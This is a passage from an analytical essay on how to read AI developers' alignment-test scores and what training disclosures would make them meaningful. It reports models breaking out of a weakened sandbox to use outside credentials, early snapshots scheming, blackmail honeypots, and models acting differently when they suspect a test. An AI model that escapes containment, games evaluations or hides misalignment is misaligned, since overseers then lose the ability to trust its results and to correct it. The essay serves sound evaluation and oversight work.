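Whether a model used an outside credential is mostly a matter of record, so AI graders with shared assumptions are less of a concern here. The smaller differences still call for caution. If the 1,800 scenarios were variations on 60 basic situations, and a model behaved the same way in every variation of a situation, then 3.1% and 3.3% would each amount to about two situations and 5.1% to about three. The falls from 39% to 21% and then to 3.1% would still be clear, going from roughly 23 situations to 13 and then to two.

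Another result shows that a low rate on one test may reveal little about a similar test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its restricted environment in Anthropic's simulations of technical work, but in the weakened sandbox it used something from outside in 21% of scenarios.

Mythos 5.2's low rate calls for caution because both versions expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Suspicion alone could explain the low rate only if it were very common. Suppose Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5 but never breaks out when it is suspicious. It would have to be suspicious in about 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, or in 85% starting from Mythos 5.1's rate. Those shares are high but possible, since a model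 can be suspicious without mentioning it.

Suspecting a test could also make a model more likely to break out. In the cybersecurity simulations, models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as fake. The remarks therefore make the 3.1% less certain without showing whether it is too low or too high.

The larger doubt is whether the model was exposed to similar tasks in training. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had good reason to train later models to respect limits. If it used tasks that resembled the weakened sandbox, the 3.1% would have a lower likelihood ratio than the same figure from a model without that training, and the comparison with Mythos 5 would exaggerate the change in disposition.

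Outside testers may also have used a different version from the one released. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security. But thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Using a stronger early version is a cautious way to test what a model can do, but results about how a model tends to behave carry over only if later training didn't change that tendency.

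### The same steps with OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. Anthropic's claim for Opus 5 had the same form. A claim like this ranks a new model against the previous one but doesn't establish how well either stays within scope.

The selection step is easier here because OpenAI has described how it uses fixed tests to compare models and try out fixes. A good score on one of these tests therefore has a lower ratio than a clean result from a new round of auditing. It would be unfair to hold this openness against OpenAI, since a developer that described nothing might be doing the same or more.

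The variants step changes the estimate most. Because GPT-6.1 Astra failed on scope, a reader should start from a lower base rate for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-6. If OpenAI used a scope test to guide the repair, a pass on that test might have a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2. As an illustration, a 10% base rate would then become a probability between 10% and 18%, and an 80% base rate would become one between 80% and 89%. GPT-6.2 also showed more frequent signs of recognising tests, which is a reason to stay near the bottom of each range.

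### Common reading errors

The most common mistake is to treat "most aligned yet" as an absolute level. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox but still used something from outside it in a fifth of the scenarios. A better-behaved model can also be more dangerous if it is more capable. *Overview*, a wiki summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, calls that model Anthropic's best aligned but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, even though destructive actions had fallen to 0.8% from 25% two generations earlier. Similarly, *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's risk rating for Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

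Readers also compare models that had different exposure to test-like training data. The clearest case is Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which both had near-zero blackmail scores, although only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypots resembling the test. Differences in safeguards can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports coding and computer-use tests run without the extra safeguards that users get, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Comparing that result with one from a model tested with its safeguards on would make Opus 5.5 look worse than it is.

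Another error is to count several tests of the same design as independent. Suppose an audit produces six measures, and aligned models always do well on all of them. Half of misaligned models recognise the auditor's style and also do well on all six, while the other half do well on each measure 10% of the time. A good result on one measure is then 1.8 times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. Multiplying six of these ratios gives 36, which would raise a 10% probability of alignment to 80%. The correct ratio for all six is 2, little more than for one measure, because nearly every misaligned model that does well on all six recognised the auditor's style. That ratio raises the probability to only 18%.

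Finally, missing information is usually only weak evidence of gaming, though some readers take it as proof. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained on the test. Suppose also that developers who trained on the test leave this out of the summary 90% of the time, and that developers who didn't train on it fail to say so 70% of the time because it never occurred to them. Silence then raises the probability of such training from 50% to 56%. In the standard example, this lowers the probability that a passing model is aligned from 16.7% to about 15%, while a reader who took the silence as proof would lower it to 10.4%. Silence is stronger evidence when a developer has reported something in several earlier cards and then stops, because forgetting is then an unlikely explanation.

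## What developers would have to disclose

Developers already know, or could look up, most of what a reader has to guess when interpreting a safety score. Seven disclosures would remove much of that guesswork. The table ranks them by how much an answer could change a reader's conclusion. The last column gives the lowest and highest probability of alignment that different answers produce in the worked examples.

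| Disclosure | What it informs | Probability of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Every variant and snapshot tested, with its result | Base rate | 8% to 86% |
| Results before and after safety training, on tests unlike the training data | Base rate | 10% to 61% |
| The training data closest to each test | Likelihood ratio | 11% to 57% |
| Whether scores or graders entered the reward | Both | 21% to 64% |
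| Which tests were held out | Likelihood ratio | 10% to 50% |
| How often staff saw results and acted on them | Both | 37% to 50% |
| The release rule, and when the developer fixed it | Likelihood ratio | Little effect if the developer publishes the full count |

In the variants row, the range runs from a first pass after nine failures to a pass on the first attempt. The before-and-after row compares a recipe that raises the base rate to 60% with one that leaves it at 10%. The third row covers ten clean honeypot runs, with or without heavy training on look-alikes. The reward row covers a model with a clean record, and the answer depends on whether the developer penalised suspicious-looking reasoning. The held-out row compares a pass on an untouched test with a pass after heavy training. The sixth row depends on whether the developer discarded failing models or repaired them, using repairs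 that work a third of the time.

The release rule comes last only because publishing the number of bad runs makes most of it unnecessary. Suppose, as before, that aligned models misbehave in 0.5% of runs and misaligned ones in 5%, and that a developer announces only that its model passed a hundred-run test. If passing meant no bad runs, the probability that the model is aligned rises from 10% to 92%. If passing allowed up to three, the probability rises only to 30%. A reader who has the count doesn't need to know the passing threshold, but still needs the date the rule was set to tell whether the developer changed the threshold after seeing the result.

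The order is rough because the examples started from different assumptions. The answers also overlap, so someone who already knows which training data came closest to a test learns less from hearing that the test was held out. A held-out result is probably the best choice for a developer that wants to disclose only one thing, since it is a single number and reveals almost nothing about the training.

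### A specimen statement

For example, the developer of a hypothetical model might fill in such a statement for a test of 400 honeypots in which the model handles a company's email. The model behaved badly in two runs, so the headline score is 0.5%.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Closest training data | Searches by wording and by meaning found no test items. The nearest data are 6,000 conversations in which users ask for advice about dilemmas at work. The AI never acts in them. We attach the ten nearest. |
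| Rewards | We did not use the test's grader in training. Another grader penalised lying to users in chat. No grader saw the model's written reasoning. |
| Variants and snapshots | We tested four variants. Bad runs in 400: A had 31, B had 13 and D had 9. Three snapshots of C had 17, 6 and 2, and we released the last. |
| Results acted on | Staff read the failures of A and B and changed the training data after each. C is the result. |
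| Release rule | At most 4 bad runs in 400. We fixed this on 3 March, ran the first test on 10 April and have not changed the rule. |
| Held-out test | Outsiders wrote 200 honeypots set in hospitals and banks and ran them after we had chosen C. It had 5 bad runs, or 2.5%. |
| Before and after safety training | Our test: 72 bad runs, then 2. The held-out test: 32, then 5. |
| Checks | The outsiders read our log of test runs and searched the training data. They did not interview staff. |

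A reader of this statement should quote 2.5% for situations of this kind, with a range of roughly 1% to 6%, rather than the headline 0.5%. Safety training removed 97% of the bad runs on the developer's own test and 84% on the held-out one. Some of that gap may be chance, but two rounds of fixing failures would produce a similar gap. The 84% is good evidence that the training changed how the model behaves in situations the developer never worked on. The figures for freshly drawn variants don't apply to C, because the developer arrived at it by repairing A and B.

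### What developers have told METR

The closest existing example of such a statement is METR's assurance checklist, a list of assumptions its analysis depends on that only the developer can confirm. METR introduced it in August 2025 for its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

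METR then gave Anthropic a similar checklist about Claude Opus 4, and printed the questions in full in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Several belong on the list above. One assumption was that the model had never received a negative reward for written reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking. Another was that no snapshot from any point in training had been seen underperforming on purpose or trying to make evaluation results misleading, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this. The checklist did not cover how closely the training data resembled the alignment tests, how many variants Anthropic had tried, or what result would have stopped the release. METR had designed it mainly to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

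Anthropic answered every item, but METR could not publish the answers. We know that one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but it needed correcting even though Anthropic was describing its own training to an outside reviewer in a formal process.

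METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model, and about what the company had done in response. A reader of the Claude 4 card would want to know this, since Apollo had found an early version scheming. Anthropic shared evidence with METR, but the review doesn't describe it.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

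Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any disagreement. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified. The redacted material included how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models and how the models differ between generations. METR was judging whether sabotage by Opus 4 was likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and much of the argument rested on the model's limited abilities. The same redactions would matter more to someone interpreting a safety score.

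A month later, OpenAI allowed METR to publish more. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed each assumption it had relied on next to a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. For example, OpenAI asserted that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. This layout is worth copying because readers can see which conclusions depend on each assertion. But METR took the assertions as true without verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, and METR did not assess the model's alignment.

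An assertion like that one depends heavily on the word "direct". A developer can put pressure on written reasoning by accident, as OpenAI has reported doing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by an outside researcher, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A developer can also apply pressure indirectly, by noticing alarming reasoning and adding training examples with nicer reasoning.

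### More access, with conditions

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No company had the right to approve the report. The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. This information is more useful for judging what an AI agent could get away with than for explaining how a model came to do well on a test.

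METR discloses that any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases METR held back an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

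A statement like that is useful because it isn't always favorable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's later report, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, includes a warning that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers can at least tell that they have to take more of that report on trust than the earlier one.

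METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since gone further, proposing to analyse a developer's internal incidents and "whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment". METR raised the same worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. Resolving it would require studying the training itself, and the answer would directly affect estimates of the share of misaligned models that pass. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

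OpenAI agreed to part of this disclosure in November 2026, when it signed up four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. METR gets snapshots, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Apollo Research gets relevant training data and "training intervention records", and will assess, among other claims, whether training gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may later learn how their results are used in release decisions. Together, these arrangements partly cover most of the seven disclosures, though for different models and at different times.

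The assessors are limited in what they can check and publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to add people to the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. These limits still seem like a problem to me, because staff may know about a fix that nobody logged, and an assessor who can't talk to them freely is less likely to hear of it.

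### How much checking is worth

The reader in the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on the test, and so gives a passing model a 16.7% chance of being aligned. The developer then denies training on the test. We assume that every developer who did not train on the test would deny it, and that one in five of those who did would also deny it, mostly because they overlooked data similar to the test. The denial then raises the probability of alignment to 30%. If an outside check cut the false denials to one in fifty, the denial would raise it to 46%, close to the 50% the reader would give if certain that the developer had not trained on the test.

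The check is therefore more useful than a bare denial, even if it is imperfect. An outsider who reads the log of test runs and searches the training data for text resembling the test questions would catch most honest mistakes, and most of the problems on record so far are honest mistakes.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes what outsiders could examine in practice. The least intrusive option is to test snapshots of the model from training. Outsiders could either send the developer a fixed set of tests to run or get direct access and adapt the tests as they go. The author prefers direct access, and estimates a somewhat over 50% chance that scheming, if it arises, would be visible at some point in training and much harder to find in the finished model.

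Outsiders could then inspect the training data, including the reward models and the transcripts that earned rewards. A snapshot test can show that a model behaves well in order to pass, but only the training transcripts can show that training repeatedly rewarded it for doing so.

The essay's third proposal is that developers log their interventions. Each time a developer changes course, it would record what it saw and what it did in response, such as fixing a broken grader and rerunning from an earlier point, or adding data to overwrite a bad habit. Each response can be reasonable on its own while together they amount to optimizing against the warning signs, which the essay calls "meta-optimization pressure". The log would show how often staff saw results and acted on them, and it would reveal much less than the data would. According to the essay, nobody yet knows how much of this pressure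 is acceptable. I don't think that is a reason to wait, since nobody will find out without the logs.

### What the rules require

The law requires little of this disclosure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closest to covering the disclosures listed here. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with a high-level account of the training method and data, but the public sees at most a summary. The report describes versions that are released or put into use, so it can omit a variant that the developer dropped after a bad result. The code also treats keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings, as one mark of a valid evaluation. This addresses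 leaked test items but not training scenarios that resemble them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require developers to disclose how they optimized the model before the assessment, but three other provisions would help anyone who wanted to find out. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who report such risks.

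New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would be valuable, but repeating a test on the same model gives the same score without showing what produced it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. Both states' rules may be short-lived. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a claim by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that a draft federal bill the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

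Voluntary standards are more specific about train-test overlap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, a 2024 paper by Andy Zhang and colleagues, argues that a test result means little if nobody knows how much of the test was in the training data. Of the 30 developers they examined, nine reported the overlap. Four of those had released their training data, so anyone could measure it, and five had published their own figures and methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on a hundred points of disclosure, included train-test overlap in its 2025 edition.

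Both efforts mainly cover tests of ability. Extending them to safety tests would help, but overlap statistics usually count matching runs of text, and that count would probably have been near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5's honeypot training. None of these laws or standards calls for developers to disclose the number of variants tested, which could change a reader's judgment of a score more than any other disclosure.

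### The case against disclosure

Developers' most obvious objection is that training methods are trade secrets. The Apollo essay distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data or millions of lines of model reasoning, is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can let outsiders study it on the company's computers and limit how much leaves. Other secrets, such as where the company gets its training tasks, fit in a sentence, and reviewers will remember them. For those, the essay suggests starting with old training runs, or with the short stretch of data between two snapshots that behave very differently. Reviewers could also write the search instructions and get back only scores and a few of the top examples.

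Much of the specimen statement needs no such care, because a competitor would learn little from the date of a release rule or from the fact that variant B had 13 bad runs. The number of full training runs might reveal something about budgets, so a developer worried about this could give the number of failures as a range. In the easy-or-hard example, a reader given "three to five failures" could still work out that the probability is between 10% and 21%.

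A more awkward objection is that disclosure can teach the test to future models, which may train on a public statement that names the honeypots, describes the grader and attaches similar training examples. METR put a canary string at the end of its review of Anthropic's report, but, as with the blackmail test, other people's accounts won't include it. A developer can describe how a test relates to the training data without printing the test. It can also give the test items to an outside body and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the items that changes if anyone alters them. The hash can later prove that the test existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that nobody trained on it.

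A test can also stop being held out, because developers can use it to guide the training of the next model. This may happen with the fixed tests that OpenAI tracks across generations of models. A statement should therefore give the date and the model for which each test was held out.

It is hard to define "similar" data. If the form has a yes-or-no question, the developer has to choose a cut-off, and an honest developer with a broad definition will look worse than a careless one with a narrow definition. The specimen avoids this by requiring the nearest examples, however close or distant they are. The developer should also say why it made any data that cover the tested behaviour. Anthropic's staff knew they had generated honeypots to reduce blackmail, and readers would have learned more from that purpose than from any measure of similarity.

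The strongest objection is that readers punish candour. In the easy-or-hard example, a developer who admits to three failures before its first pass gets an estimate of 21%. If it says nothing, a reader who makes no allowance for the silence estimates 53%. Legal risk also gives company lawyers an obvious reason to advise saying less, or even keeping fewer records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

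Asking every developer the same questions removes much of this penalty, because a developer who admits a problem is no longer compared with one who stayed silent. Treating an honest disclosure more leniently than the same fact discovered later would also help. But readers can't promise not to react to bad news. If three failures make alignment less likely, the estimate should fall. The best readers can do is be at least as hard on developers who don't answer.

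### Reading silence

Economists have an argument for being much harder on developers who withhold information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, those with good products will disclose it, so buyers can assume the worst about any seller who doesn't.

The easy-or-hard example shows how this unravels. Suppose every developer keeps testing variants until one passes, and can prove how many failed first. A reader first puts silent developers at 53%. Developers with no failures would get 86% by disclosing, and those with one would get 68%, so both groups disclose. Silence now means at least two failures, which lowers the estimate for a silent developer to 15%. Developers with two failures would get 41% and those with three would get 21%, so they disclose as well, and the estimate for silent developers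 falls to 9%. The estimate ends up at about 8%, the same as for the worst records.

A real developer's silence doesn't justify so harsh a conclusion, because the conditions for it rarely hold. Developers may not have the information. If half of them never kept a count, silence lowers the estimate only to about 42%, and readers can't distinguish a silent developer with two failures from one that never counted. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without mentioning any pre-release safety tests, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run none or had chosen not to report them. Requiring developers to keep a log would make silence more informative, even if they didn't have to publish the log.

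The argument also depends on readers being able to check the claims. If anyone can write "no variants failed" without risk, developers with nine failures will write it too, and a developer with none gains nothing by saying so. Developers may keep even good results private for fear of giving away trade secrets. Readers also have to notice when a developer has left something out. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people receiving information were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld it, which made withholding profitable.

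Delays in reporting can also make a lack of published incidents hard to interpret. OpenAI admits that its past reports of misaligned behaviour were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it had several incidents to publish together or until it released a new system card. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the framework OpenAI adopted to speed this up, under which any employee can ask for an incident to be published and technical staff decide. A month without reports was very weak evidence of an absence of incidents before the framework and is somewhat stronger evidence now, though readers still don't see the requests that staff turn down.

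A refusal to answer a particular question is easier to interpret than general silence, because the developer can't have just forgotten to mention the subject. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo report when the company declines to attest to something Apollo learned from employees, and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. By contrast, a company that quietly withdrew from METR's 2026 exercise would have left no trace. Until developers have to answer, outside reviewers could get much of the benefit by publishing their questions and marking which ones the developer declined.
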